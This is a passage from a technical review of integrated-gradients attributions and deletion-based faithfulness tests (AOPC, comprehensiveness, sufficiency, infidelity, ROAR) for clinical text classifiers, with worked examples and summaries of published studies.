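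The score of a word split into several tokens can be the sum or the mean of its token scores. Suppose "ex" scores 0.10, "##tub" 0.25 and "##ated" 0.05, while "pain" is a single token with a score of 0.20. The sum for "extubated" is 0.40, twice the score of "pain". The mean is 0.13, which ranks "pain" higher. Only the sum preserves completeness, because the mean leaves 0.27 of the change in output out of the total.

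Fan and colleagues used the mean, as did Knafou, Haas and colleagues (2023) in *Ensemble of deep learning language models*, which classified research papers on COVID-19 by study type. The mean prevents long words from ranking high merely because they have many pieces, but it penalises words that the vocabulary doesn't contain whole, and in clinical text these are often the technical terms. It also fits deletion tests poorly, because removing "extubated" removes all three of its pieces together.

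Scores can also be added across the words in a phrase. In the agency study, "not" received most of the score in sentences that called someone "not lazy", so the team used a grammar parser to group related words and added their scores. The same step could join "no" to "metastases" in a radiology report and preserve completeness.

### Averages over many notes

Scores for single notes don't show what a model relies on in general, so many studies average them over a test set. Fan and colleagues kept the 15 highest-scoring words of each report, then divided each word's total score by its number of occurrences. A word that ranked in the top 15 once with a score of 0.9 would outrank a word that did so in 100 reports with an average of 0.5. The average alone doesn't show whether the score for "huge" came from many reports or a handful. Knafou and colleagues required at least five occurrences to guard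 against such flukes, but this also removes rare words that are decisive when they appear.

Averaging signed scores can hide a word's importance. If "mets" scores +0.5 in notes that report suspected metastases and −0.5 in notes that rule them out, its average may be close to zero even though the model uses it every time. Reporting the spread of the scores, or the average absolute score alongside the signed average, would reveal this.

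Filters can remove words that matter. Fan and colleagues dropped words of one or two characters, which include "no". A BERT tokenizer also splits "2.3 cm" into "2", ".", "3" and "cm", all short enough for the filter to remove. Lesion size could therefore hardly appear in their word list, although it was the most influential of the tumour characteristics that the team extracted from the reports and entered separately. Gao and colleagues excluded numbers as well. They also put high-scoring common words such as "in", "to" and "with" into a separate group because, on medical grounds, these seemed unlikely to distinguish patients who died from those who survived. A high score for "with" may be noise, or it may come from a template that one ward uses for its sickest patients, but a clinician who sees only the medical terms can't investigate.

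Lu, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Building a trustworthy AI differential diagnosis application*, examined the odd words before removing them. Their model separates Crohn's disease from intestinal tuberculosis in Chinese endoscopy reports. They used t-tests to find phrases whose scores differed between the two diseases, and the list included "Crohn's disease" itself, "after treatment for Crohn's disease" and stock phrases about inserting the colonoscope. Dropping these phrases from the published list would have left the model unchanged, so doctors put unwanted phrases on a blacklist and the team retrained the model with a penalty on those phrases' scores. Accuracy fell from 84% to 83% on the original data but rose from 50% to 70% on a noisy data set. The retrained model's list gained "cobblestone-like", a characteristic sign of Crohn's disease, but it also contained "biopsy of 4 pieces",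 so the model may still have been using shortcuts.

### The path through the embeddings

The last choice is the path, which matters because most points on the usual straight line match no real text. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured the average distance from the points on the path to the nearest real word embedding, and designed a bent path to reduce that distance.

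Discretized integrated gradients starts at the word and searches its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for a suitable next point on the path. It then adjusts the chosen neighbour's embedding so that each of the 768 numbers lies between the word's value and the baseline's value. The adjusted embedding becomes the next point, and the search continues from there towards the baseline. The method takes gradients at these points instead of at points on the straight line. Since the path still runs from the baseline to the note, completeness holds apart from numerical error.

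Sanyal and Ren tested two versions of their method, with PAD as the baseline, on three BERT-type models and three sets of film reviews. They report better results than plain integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For BERT on one set of short reviews, deleting the top 20% of words lowered the predicted probability by 0.292 with their better version and by 0.237 with the plain method. For RoBERTa, however, the same version had slightly lower comprehensiveness than the plain method on all three sets.

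The advantage disappeared when Enguehard repeated the comparison with MASK as the baseline. Plain integrated gradients did better in 26 of 27 comparisons, which covered three measures on the same nine combinations. The choice of baseline seems to have mattered more than the shape of the path. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) describes a later variant that places evenly spaced points on the straight line, then looks for the nearest word to each.

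Enguehard saw a different problem with the usual path. Because all the words change at once, the blended text may mean something quite different from the original. His alternative, sequential integrated gradients, handles one word at a time. For each word, the baseline is the full text with only that word replaced by MASK, and the path changes only that word's embedding. Adding up the scores for word i over the embedding dimensions j gives

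Σ_j SIG_ij = F(x) − F(x with word i masked)

Each word's score is the change in output from masking that word alone, so the method gives the same number as single-word deletion with MASK as the replacement. Enguehard then divides all the scores in a text by a common factor, which doesn't affect their ranking. The scores no longer add up to the difference between the full text and a fully masked one, and they miss the importance of redundant words. In the three-word note from the previous section, "metastases" and "mets" would each score 0 and "headache" 0.10, the same misleading result as with the plain gradient.

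In Enguehard's tests, sequential integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness than the plain method in seven of nine combinations, with the largest gain from 0.307 to 0.390. But comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing words, so it favours the sequential method, which is equivalent to deletion. Aghababaei and colleagues retested both methods with a zero baseline and found no improvement, except in comprehensiveness for texts of up to ten tokens. On their shortest texts, the sequential method took 4.7 seconds per text and the plain method 0.45. The difference grows with length, and the sequential method would need 25,600 gradient calculations for a 512-token note at 50 steps per token. For clinical notes, the evidence favours the plain method. Anyone who wants the sequential scores can get them with less computation by masking each word in turn.

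### What clinical studies report

The table lists what four clinical studies state about these choices in their main articles.

| Study | Baseline input | Output | Sign | Word pieces | Filtering and averaging | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fan and colleagues, kidney tumours | Not stated | Probability | Removed | Mean | Words of 1–2 characters dropped; top 15 per report; average per occurrence | 50 |
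| Popescu and colleagues, causes of death | Not stated | Not stated | Kept | Joined, method not stated | None; single certificates shown | Not stated |
| Gao and colleagues, heart failure | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Left separate | Numbers and tokens of 1–2 characters dropped; common words listed apart | Not stated |
| Lu and colleagues, Crohn's disease | PAD | Probability | Kept | Characters summed into words | Phrases selected by variance and t-tests | Not stated |

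Only Lu and colleagues name their baseline, and only Fan and colleagues give the number of steps. None of the four articles contains enough detail for another team to reproduce the scores, even with the same model and notes.

Stating only that the team used default settings would leave the baseline unclear. The usage example in PyHealth's documentation calls the default a zero baseline, but the code uses the unknown token for text and diagnosis codes. A team that relied on the example could therefore report the wrong baseline without knowing it. Others could catch the error if the team published the model's output on the baseline input alongside the word scores.

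## Running a deletion test

Integrated gradients ranks the words in a note, whatever baseline and output a team chooses. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly when a deletion test removes the top-ranked words and slowly when it removes the bottom-ranked ones.

### The procedure

1. Run the classifier on the full note and record the output for the class that the scores explain. Keep measuring that class, even if the prediction changes along the way.
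2. Add up the scores of word pieces, then rank the words from the highest attribution to the lowest.
3. Delete the top word and record the output. Delete the second word as well, without putting the first one back, and continue down the ranking.
4. Go back to the full note and delete from the bottom of the ranking upwards.
5. Go back again and delete in random order. Repeat this many times and average the results.
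6. Plot the fall in output against the number of deleted words, with one curve for each kind of order.

"Deleting" can mean cutting a word out or putting a neutral token in its place, and the choice can change the result.

The random curve is the control, because almost any note loses information as words are deleted. A fall in output is evidence for the ranking only if it is steeper than the fall from random deletion. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, made this comparison for image classifiers, replacing small squares of each picture with random pixels in the order given by a heat-map. On one of their three photo collections, heat-maps based on the plain gradient did worse than a random order.

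A single random order can score well by chance, so the control needs several. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) averages 10 random runs over thousands of documents. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) uses 100 random orderings and reports a 95% interval, which is more useful because a ranking that scores inside the interval may be no better than chance. Beating random order is still easy in a clinical note, because most randomly chosen words are fillers such as "the" and "with".

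### One word at a time or cumulatively

The procedure above is cumulative. In single-word deletion, each word is restored before the next is deleted, so the drop in output is measured separately for each word. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls the cumulative procedure incremental deletion and the single-word procedure single deletion.

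Deleting one word at a time allows a direct comparison between each word's effect on the output and its attribution. It is also a simple way to check that a word with no effect on the output has a score of zero. But it misses redundant words, and so does sequential integrated gradients.

Cumulative deletion can reveal a redundant pair of words once both are gone. But the drop in the model's score at each step also depends on the words deleted earlier, so it can't be attributed solely to the word deleted at that step. The result can therefore support or undermine the ranking as a whole, but it doesn't measure the importance of any one word.

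### One note or a whole test set

A clinician who doubts the highlights on one note needs the curve for that note, measured in probability or logits. A developer may instead delete the top words from every note in a test set and track accuracy. This shows whether the classifier's performance depends on the kind of words the method picks out, but it can miss large changes in probability. If deletion lowers the probability of the metastases protocol from 99% to 60%, the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

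Accuracy curves are easier to read when the notes the model classified correctly are separate from those it misclassified. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) describes three such experiments with layer-wise relevance propagation and a gradient method.

- For correctly classified documents, deleting the words with the highest scores for the true class should make accuracy fall from 100%.
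- For misclassified documents, deleting the words with the lowest scores for the true class should make accuracy rise from zero, because those words argued against the right answer.
- Also for misclassified documents, deleting the words with the highest scores for the wrongly predicted class should have a similar effect.

The second experiment worked for relevance propagation, which gives signed scores. With the gradient method, the lowest scores were mostly zeros, and deleting the words with those scores had even less effect than deleting random words. When scores are signed, the lowest-ranked words oppose the class, so deleting them should raise the output. The output should stay level if the scores are absolute values, because the lowest-ranked words then hardly matter.

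Accuracy is the wrong measure for rare conditions. Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023), in *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, trained a classifier on transcripts of calls to a Copenhagen helpline. Only 757 of the 344,030 test calls were strokes, and the published error rates imply an accuracy of about 99.5%. If deletions made the model label every call as non-stroke, accuracy would rise to 99.8%, but the F1 score, which combines the share of strokes found with the share of stroke predictions that are correct, would drop from about 36% to zero.

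### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer. Let m(x) be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text x, and let r be the words that an explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

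sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model becomes much less confident in its prediction when the selected words are removed. Low sufficiency means that the model is almost as confident with only the selected words. The name "sufficiency" is misleading because a lower score indicates more sufficient words. Either measure can be negative, which means that the model became more confident when part of the text was removed.

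An attribution method scores every word, so a deletion test needs a rule for how many words count as selected. ERASER either uses the average length of the evidence that people marked in that dataset, or takes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averages the results. For a 400-token note, the second option selects the top 4, 20, 40, 80 and 200 tokens, so comprehensiveness takes six runs of the model, including one on the full note. Deleting one token at a time would take 401 runs. The percentages don't suit short texts. In a nine-word MRI order, even 10% is less than one word, so deleting word by word makes more sense.

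### The area over the perturbation curve

Samek and colleagues introduced the usual way to reduce a deletion curve to one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It is the average fall in output over the K steps of a cumulative deletion:

AOPC = (1/K) × Σ_{k=1}^{K} [F(x) − F(x without the first k words in the order)]

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses this form. Deleting words from the top of the ranking gives comprehensiveness, and deleting them from the bottom gives sufficiency, since only the top-ranked words remain.

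For example, the three-word note from the section on computing integrated gradients has an output F of 1. Either cancer word is enough for 0.9 of that, and "headache" adds the other 0.1. Integrated gradients gives "metastases" and "mets" 0.45 each and "headache" 0.10. Deleting "metastases" first leaves F at 1 because "mets" is still there. Deleting "mets" next lowers F to 0.1, and deleting "headache" lowers it to 0. In the reverse order, deleting "headache" lowers F to 0.9, deleting the first cancer word leaves it there, and deleting the second lowers it to 0.

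| Order of deletion | Fall after one word | After two | After three | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top first (comprehensiveness) | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.633 |
| Bottom first (sufficiency) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Random, mean of all six orders | 0.033 | 0.367 | 1.0 | 0.467 |

Integrated gradients beats random order on both measures. The plain gradient, which ranks "headache" first, does worse than random on both, with a comprehensiveness of 0.4 and a sufficiency of 0.633, the reverse of the scores for integrated gradients. But two of the six possible orders reach a comprehensiveness of 0.633, so a random ranking has a one-in-three chance of matching integrated gradients. One very short text can't provide strong evidence for a ranking.

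AOPC values from different studies may not be comparable even when the curves are identical. Samek et al. and DeYoung et al. also count the starting point, where the fall is zero, and divide by K + 1, which would turn 0.633 into 0.475 and 0.4 into 0.3. ERASER stops at 50% of the tokens, while the formula above continues until none are left. A report of an AOPC should therefore give the steps and the divisor.

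A report of a deletion test should also give the result for random importance scores, as DeYoung and colleagues do, averaged over 10 runs. Without it, a result close to random might be mistaken for a small but real effect. On film reviews, LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random scores. On a dataset of factual claims to verify, ranking words by the model's attention weights gave 0.037, and random scores gave 0.034. Sufficiency on that dataset was 0.122 for both attention weights and random scores.

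### Good on one measure and poor on the other

Comprehensiveness measures whether the prediction depends on the selected words, and sufficiency measures whether those words alone are enough to produce it. If an explanation selects only "metastases" in the three-word note, F stays at 0.9 with that word alone, so its sufficiency is an excellent 0.1. Its comprehensiveness is zero, because deleting "metastases" leaves "mets" in the note and F doesn't change. Clinical notes often repeat information, so this pattern should be common.

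The opposite happens when the model needs several words together. In the variant of the note where the model needs both cancer words, deleting "metastases" lowers the output by 0.9, but keeping only "metastases" gives an output of 0. The same selection now has high comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency.

Which of two rankings scores better can depend on the measure. In the original example, the order "metastases", "headache", "mets" has a sufficiency of 0.367, which is better than the 0.4 of integrated gradients and the best possible for any order. Its comprehensiveness is also 0.367, which is the worst possible. Putting "headache" second makes sense if the aim is to keep the output high with few words, because a second cancer word does not raise the output further.

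Edin and colleagues show that the model limits both sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. They tried every order of four words on two small functions. When either word of a pair was enough, the best possible sufficiency was 0.325, but comprehensiveness could not exceed 0.6. When the function needed both words, comprehensiveness could reach 0.925, but sufficiency could not fall below 0.65. A middling score may therefore be the best that a model allows, and they propose rescaling scores to these limits.

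Trained models show the same conflict. On ERASER's dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, attention weights did better than random scores on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better). In the image tests of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, top-first and bottom-first deletion ranked the methods in opposite orders. Edge detection, which finds outlines in a picture without using the classifier, was among the best methods in the bottom-first test.

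Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the measure has to match what a highlight is meant to show, which can be either that the prediction depends on the highlighted words or that those words suffice for it. On that view, a developer who wants to know whether removing a template phrase would change predictions needs comprehensiveness. A clinician who will read only the highlighted words, and wants to know whether the model could have reached its prediction from them, needs sufficiency.

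### Words that count against the prediction

In a binary classifier, words with negative scores support the other class, so deleting them should raise the output. Ordinary AOPC doesn't account for this because it is based on the assumption that every deletion should lower the output.

Suppose a model gives metastases a probability of 0.6. "Mets" adds 0.3 to it, "headache" adds 0.1 and "migraine" subtracts 0.3. If we delete the words in that order, from highest score to lowest, the total fall from 0.6 is 0.3 after the first deletion, 0.4 after the second and 0.1 after the third. The average fall is 0.267. Deleting "migraine" lowers this average even though the attribution method correctly gave the word a negative score.

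Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, adapted AOPC to avoid this. They delete the supporting words in order, restore the full text, then delete the opposing words in order, starting with the most negative:

AOPC = [Σ_{i=1}^{Kp} (P(x) − P(x without the top i supporting words)) + Σ_{j=1}^{Kn} (P(x without the top j opposing words) − P(x))] / (Kp + Kn)

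Here P is the probability of the positive class, and Kp and Kn are the numbers of supporting and opposing words. In the example, deleting "migraine" alone raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9, so the sign-aware score is (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.333.

It is worth reporting the scores for supporting and opposing tokens separately, because an overall score can hide a large difference between them. Zhou and colleagues tested a BERT-type model that judges whether published medical studies are methodologically rigorous. Integrated gradients scored 0.225 overall, but 0.326 for supporting tokens and only 0.026 for opposing ones. The opposing tokens may be poorly ranked, or the measure may understate how well they are ranked. The model gave a blank input a rigour probability of only 11.7%, so deleting words may lower the output regardless of which words are removed.

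### Why logits can work better near 0 and 1

ERASER measures probabilities, which barely move when the model is very sure, as the confident model in the brain MRI example showed.

To find the words behind the stroke helpline classifier's predictions, Wenstrup and colleagues removed every instance of one word from a transcript and measured the fall in the logit, averaged over the classifier's five networks. They chose logits because differences in probability are biased towards zero at the extremes, which matters here because the model classified more than 99% of calls as non-stroke. Each network has a single output, so no other class's logit could move in step and make a change look more important than it is. If a caller mentioned an arm five times, removing only one instance would leave the model with four mentions.

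They then ranked words by summing each word's squared impacts over all calls, keeping the sign of each impact. Squaring favours rare words with strong effects. A word with an impact of 2 in 10 calls scores 40, while a word with an impact of 0.2 in 500 calls scores 20, although the second has the larger sum without squaring (100 versus 20).

For calls that the model classified as strokes, the highest-ranked words were "ambulance", "blood clot", "left", "right" and "double vision". For calls it classified as non-stroke, they included "tetanus", "pregnant" and "bandage". Most of these make medical sense, but Wenstrup and colleagues note that "ambulance" may reflect the call-taker's own recognition of a stroke, which the model learned to copy. "Amager", a place name, ranked fifth among the non-stroke words and has no obvious medical meaning. Their networks received lists of the words and character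 sequences in each call, without the word order that a BERT-type model uses, so the test is more useful as an example of how to measure the change than as evidence of how a transformer would behave.

Logits have no upper or lower limit, so a few notes with very large changes can dominate the mean. Every run produces both the probability and the logit, so reporting both takes no extra computation.

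### Testing the size of the scores

AOPC uses the scores only to rank the words. Scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 get the same result as 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, although the second set overstates every contribution by a factor of two. Someone who reads a score of 0.45 as 0.45 units of output needs another test to check the size of the scores.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed infidelity for this purpose. It compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that actually occurs:

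infidelity = E[(I · Φ − (F(x) − F(x − I)))²]

I is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution the tester chooses, Φ contains the scores per unit of input, and E is the average over the draws. Lower values are better. Integrated gradients already multiplies by the distance each input moved, so for deletions we can add up the scores of the deleted words and compare the sum with the fall in output.

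The three-word note allows seven deletions: three single words, three pairs and the whole note. The scores predict the fall exactly for "headache" alone, for both cancer words together and for all three words. In the other four cases, one cancer word is deleted and the other stays, and the predicted fall is 0.45 too large. If all seven deletions are equally likely, infidelity is 4 × 0.45² / 7 = 0.116. Doubling the scores raises infidelity to 0.777 and leaves AOPC unchanged. No three scores can bring infidelity below about 0.07, because a sum of fixed scores can't represent the effect of a word that matters only when another word is missing.

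The choice of deletions can determine which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that if the only change is to replace the whole input with the baseline, every complete method, including integrated gradients, has an infidelity of zero. If the test changes one feature at a time, single-word deletion automatically has the lowest possible infidelity. A fair comparison therefore needs deletions of many sizes, and a report of infidelity should state how the team sampled them.

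## When a deletion test misleads

A deletion test can mislead because removing words from a note also makes it unlike the notes in the training data. That alone may change the output, so a drop may not come only from the lost information. If deleting "mets" from "rule out mets" lowers the probability of the metastases protocol from 95% to 60%, the test can't show how much of the drop comes from the missing diagnosis and how much from the order ending mid-phrase.

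A deletion test can make even a comma look important. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review that reads "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier scored at 0.979. Replacing the second comma with PAD lowered the score to 0.890. Replacing it with the word "a" gave 0.977, so the drop to 0.890 probably had more to do with the strange PAD token than with the lost comma.

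### Damage and lost information

To measure how large the effect of damage can be, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in a large collection of photographs. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task. The first network failed mainly because it had never learned to use damaged photographs.

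Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that off-distribution inputs are a problem but describe it differently. For one trained model, they argue, the change in input must have caused the fall, because nothing else changed. But the size of the fall may depend on more than what the model learned from data. They imagine a BERT classifier that rates the sentiment of single words. If we replace the word with MASK, the model's output is its response to MASK alone, an input that never appeared in the labelled examples. That response depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings, and so does every score calculated from it.

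Whether the gap left by a deletion matters depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital may want to know what its classifier will do when a physician leaves the reason for a scan blank. The total fall in output is then the right measure, including any part caused by the gap itself. A clinician who wants to know what the model learned about the word "mets" needs a test in which the gap has little effect.

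### Confident predictions on a broken note

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in a clinical model. They fine-tuned the encoder ModernBERT on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether the hospital stay was longer than the median. They explained its predictions with LIME, not integrated gradients. LIME computes its scores from altered copies of the text, so off-distribution inputs can distort those scores as well as the deletion test.

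Miok and colleagues wrote a short note about a 65-year-old woman with chest pain and made 500 copies with random words masked. The model gave 86 of the copies a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One of these scored 0.778 although it no longer mentioned the chest, the shortness of breath or the raised troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. They conclude that methods that perturb the text have a fundamental flaw.

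The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the model can be confident about text no clinician would write, but masking may not be the reason. The article doesn't give the score of the complete note, so we can't tell whether masking raised the 86 scores, lowered them or left them unchanged. If the complete note also scored about 0.78, the words left after masking may have been enough to produce that score. The note was also unlike the training data even before masking. It has a few dozen words and describes a suspected heart problem, while the training summaries ran to hundreds of words and came from patients with kidney stones.

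In a second experiment, on 20 real summaries, Miok and colleagues deleted LIME's ten top-ranked tokens one after another. The probability usually fell sharply after the first one or two deletions and levelled off after three or four. Deleting random tokens had a weaker, more gradual effect. The team concluded that the lower-ranked tokens contribute little. That may well be true, since a faithful ranking should produce this curve if the model relies on a few words. But the curve would also level off if the first few deletions had already moved the model to the output it gives for any badly damaged note. Miok and colleagues don't distinguish between these explanations.

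### What to put in the gap

The easiest remedy is to choose a less disruptive way of removing words. Hase and colleagues compared five ways on film reviews and sentence pairs, using ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers for each dataset. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens with each method and measured accuracy, so any difference had to come from the method of removal.

The two best methods were substituting MASK for the tokens and leaving the tokens in place with their attention mask set to zero, so that no information from them reached the rest of the text. Replacing embeddings with zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by up to 10.45 points more than MASK did. Cutting tokens out lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than zeroing the attention mask did. All four methods take one model run per altered text, so the worse ones save no computation.

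When MASK replaces deleted tokens, the first few deletions on a cumulative curve are more trustworthy than the last. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that pretraining usually hides only 12% or 15% of tokens, while a full deletion curve runs to 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning may also erase what the model learned about MASK. When Madsen et al. masked every token, their normally fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers did worse than always picking the most common class.

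Deleting words shortens the text and shifts every later word to a new position. If a clinical note is longer than 512 tokens and the software deletes words before truncating the note to that length, each deletion also brings in text from beyond the original cutoff. The developer can prevent this by truncating the note before the test begins.

### Likely replacements

Kim and colleagues avoid a fixed replacement altogether. They use BERT's ability to guess hidden words to list the tokens that could fill the gap, run the classifier with each one, and average the results according to how likely each token is:

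p(y | x without word i) = Σ_w p(y | x with w in position i) × p(w | the other words)

The attribution of the original word is the difference between the model's output on the full text and this average, in log odds. In tests on film reviews, words that people had marked as neutral got an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when the team replaced words with PAD. The method also did slightly better on their deletion test, with an area under the curve of 0.497 against 0.528 for PAD (lower is better). However, that test drew its replacement words from the same language model as the scores, which gave the method an advantage.

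The main drawback is the number of runs. Kim and colleagues ignored very unlikely tokens, which reduced the candidates from BERT's whole vocabulary to an average of 791 per position. A 400-token note would still need about 316,000 runs. A stricter cut-off left 33 tokens per position, or about 13,000 runs for the same note, and the scores still had a correlation of 0.993 with those from the full vocabulary.

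The scores also depend on the language model that supplies the candidates. Further training on film reviews lowered the score of "movie" in one example from 0.631 to 0.321. In a clinical note, likely candidates can restore the deleted information. Suppose our classifier gives the metastases protocol 0.95 with "mets" in the order, the same with "metastases" and 0.20 with "stroke". If the language model gives "metastases" and "stroke" equal probability, the average is 0.575 and "mets" appears important. If the words "breast ca" raise the probability of "metastases" to 95%, the average is 0.91 and "mets" appears to matter little, even though the classifier's outputs for the three words are the same in both cases.

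Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use a second language model to rewrite the words that an attribution method ranks highest. This editor is trained to fill masked positions so that the text fits a given label. The test masks the top 10% of tokens, has the editor fill them in to fit the classifier's second most likely class, and checks whether the prediction flips. If it doesn't, the test masks another 10%, up to half the text. The test rates an attribution method as more faithful if the prediction flips after fewer tokens are masked.

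They tried this on Gemma-2b, a small generative model, and counted an altered text as off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. When the words were chosen by one gradient method, 95% of texts with mask tokens and 20% of texts with words cut out were off-distribution for the general-purpose version of the model. For texts from the three editors, the figure was 1% to 8%. Hospitals that use a generative model as a classifier should therefore not follow the advice to use MASK, which suits BERT-type models because they were pretrained with that token.

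For Gemma fine-tuned on film reviews, the off-distribution rate was below 3% for every kind of replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this as a sign that fine-tuned models tolerate damaged text better. It could also mean that the measure stops working after fine-tuning, since research they cite found that fine-tuning made models worse at detecting unusual text.

Integrated gradients did about as well as a random ranking in their test of the fine-tuned model on film reviews. The best editor needed to mask 43.7% of tokens on average with integrated gradients, compared with 44.3% with a random ranking and 32.2% with a ranking by the size of the plain gradient. But they computed integrated gradients with only five steps, far fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so the poor result may come from numerical error.

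The editor must be trained first, and it is slow to generate long texts. Its rewrites also test the effect of replacing a word rather than removing it. Changing "rule out mets" to "rule out stroke" removes evidence for one protocol and adds evidence for another, so a changed prediction shows that the position matters but not how much "mets" contributed.

### Training the classifier on masked notes

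Another way to make masked notes less strange to a classifier is to include them in its training data. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text with the same label, keeping a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points. It raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement method then made almost no difference.

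Madsen and colleagues masked words in half of the examples in each training batch, at rates from 0% to 100%, and left the other half intact. They applied this to RoBERTa on 16 datasets, two of which contain intensive care notes from MIMIC-III labelled for diabetes and anaemia. They report no loss of performance on intact texts, although training took about twice as many passes through the data.

They also tested whether masked texts were still off-distribution. The test records the network's internal values for masked validation texts, then calculates how unusual a new masked text's values are by comparison. With masked training, texts consistently passed, apart from a few datasets at 100% masking. Passing doesn't prove that a text is in-distribution, just as a nonsignificant result in a drug trial doesn't prove that the drug has no effect.

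On film reviews, masking the words that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy much faster than masking random words. The area between the two accuracy curves was 31.8% with signed scores and 13.7% with absolute scores. Ranking words by masking them one at a time scored higher, at 51.6%, as we would expect because the test also masks words. On the diabetes notes, methods with absolute scores reached around 90%, close to the best possible result. Madsen and colleagues take this to mean that only a few words in each note are critical.

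These figures are for attribution methods, not any single set of highlights. The test recalculates the scores after each round of masking, so a redundant word can move up the ranking once the word it duplicates is masked. A clinician who sees one highlighted note sees only the first ranking.

Masked training has to happen before the hospital starts to use the classifier. A team that trains a masked version later to test the explanations is testing a different model from the one in use. The method therefore doesn't help someone who has to judge a vendor's finished product.

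### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution that takes more computation, called remove and retrain (ROAR). They compute scores for every training and test image, blank out the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels, train new networks on the modified images and measure their accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the top-ranked pixels were informative. In their tests, integrated gradients did no better than random ranking. The experiments required 540 modified datasets, with five networks trained from scratch for each setting.

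Retraining removes the mismatch between training and test data, but the new network is not the one that produced the scores. Suppose our classifier relies entirely on "mets" and ignores "breast ca". Integrated gradients highlights "mets", we remove it from every order, and the retrained classifier learns to use "breast ca" instead. Accuracy barely changes, so the explanation appears to fail even though it is faithful to the original classifier. This happens because ROAR mainly measures whether the remaining words can predict the protocol, rather than how much the original classifier relied on "mets".

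An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to defend retraining illustrates the same difference. Each data point has 16 numbers:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

Hooker and colleagues tested deletion on synthetic data in which each input has sixteen numbers. Four carry information about the label, and the other twelve contain only noise. They ranked the twelve noise numbers as most important, the worst possible order, and removed numbers in that order. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly as the noise numbers were removed. With retraining, accuracy held until they began to remove the four informative numbers. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gave a bad ranking a good score.

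But all 16 numbers share the noise η. A linear model fitted to such data generally uses the twelve noisy numbers to estimate η and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore did depend on those twelve, as the fall in its accuracy under the ordinary deletion test indicated. The retrained model learned to cancel the noise with the four numbers alone, so ROAR correctly identified which numbers the task requires.

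Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate differs from the original. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence, because inputs the new model needs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is ambiguous, because the importance scores may be wrong or the data may be redundant.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the procedure to text to reduce this ambiguity. After each round of masking and retraining, they recalculated the scores on the new model before masking more words. On the MIMIC-III diabetes notes, the plain gradient beat random masking only with this recalculation. Across eight datasets and two kinds of model, no attribution method was consistently best, and integrated gradients was rarely worth the computation, which was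 about 50 times that of the plain gradient.

The positions of the masks can also reveal the correct label. If the highest-scoring word is usually last in metastasis orders and first in stroke orders, a retrained classifier can tell the two apart by where the mask is. Accuracy then stays high for a reason unrelated to the remaining words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar give this leak as one of their reasons for abandoning retraining. For image heat-maps, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to how blurred the maps are.

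### Why scores from two models don't compare

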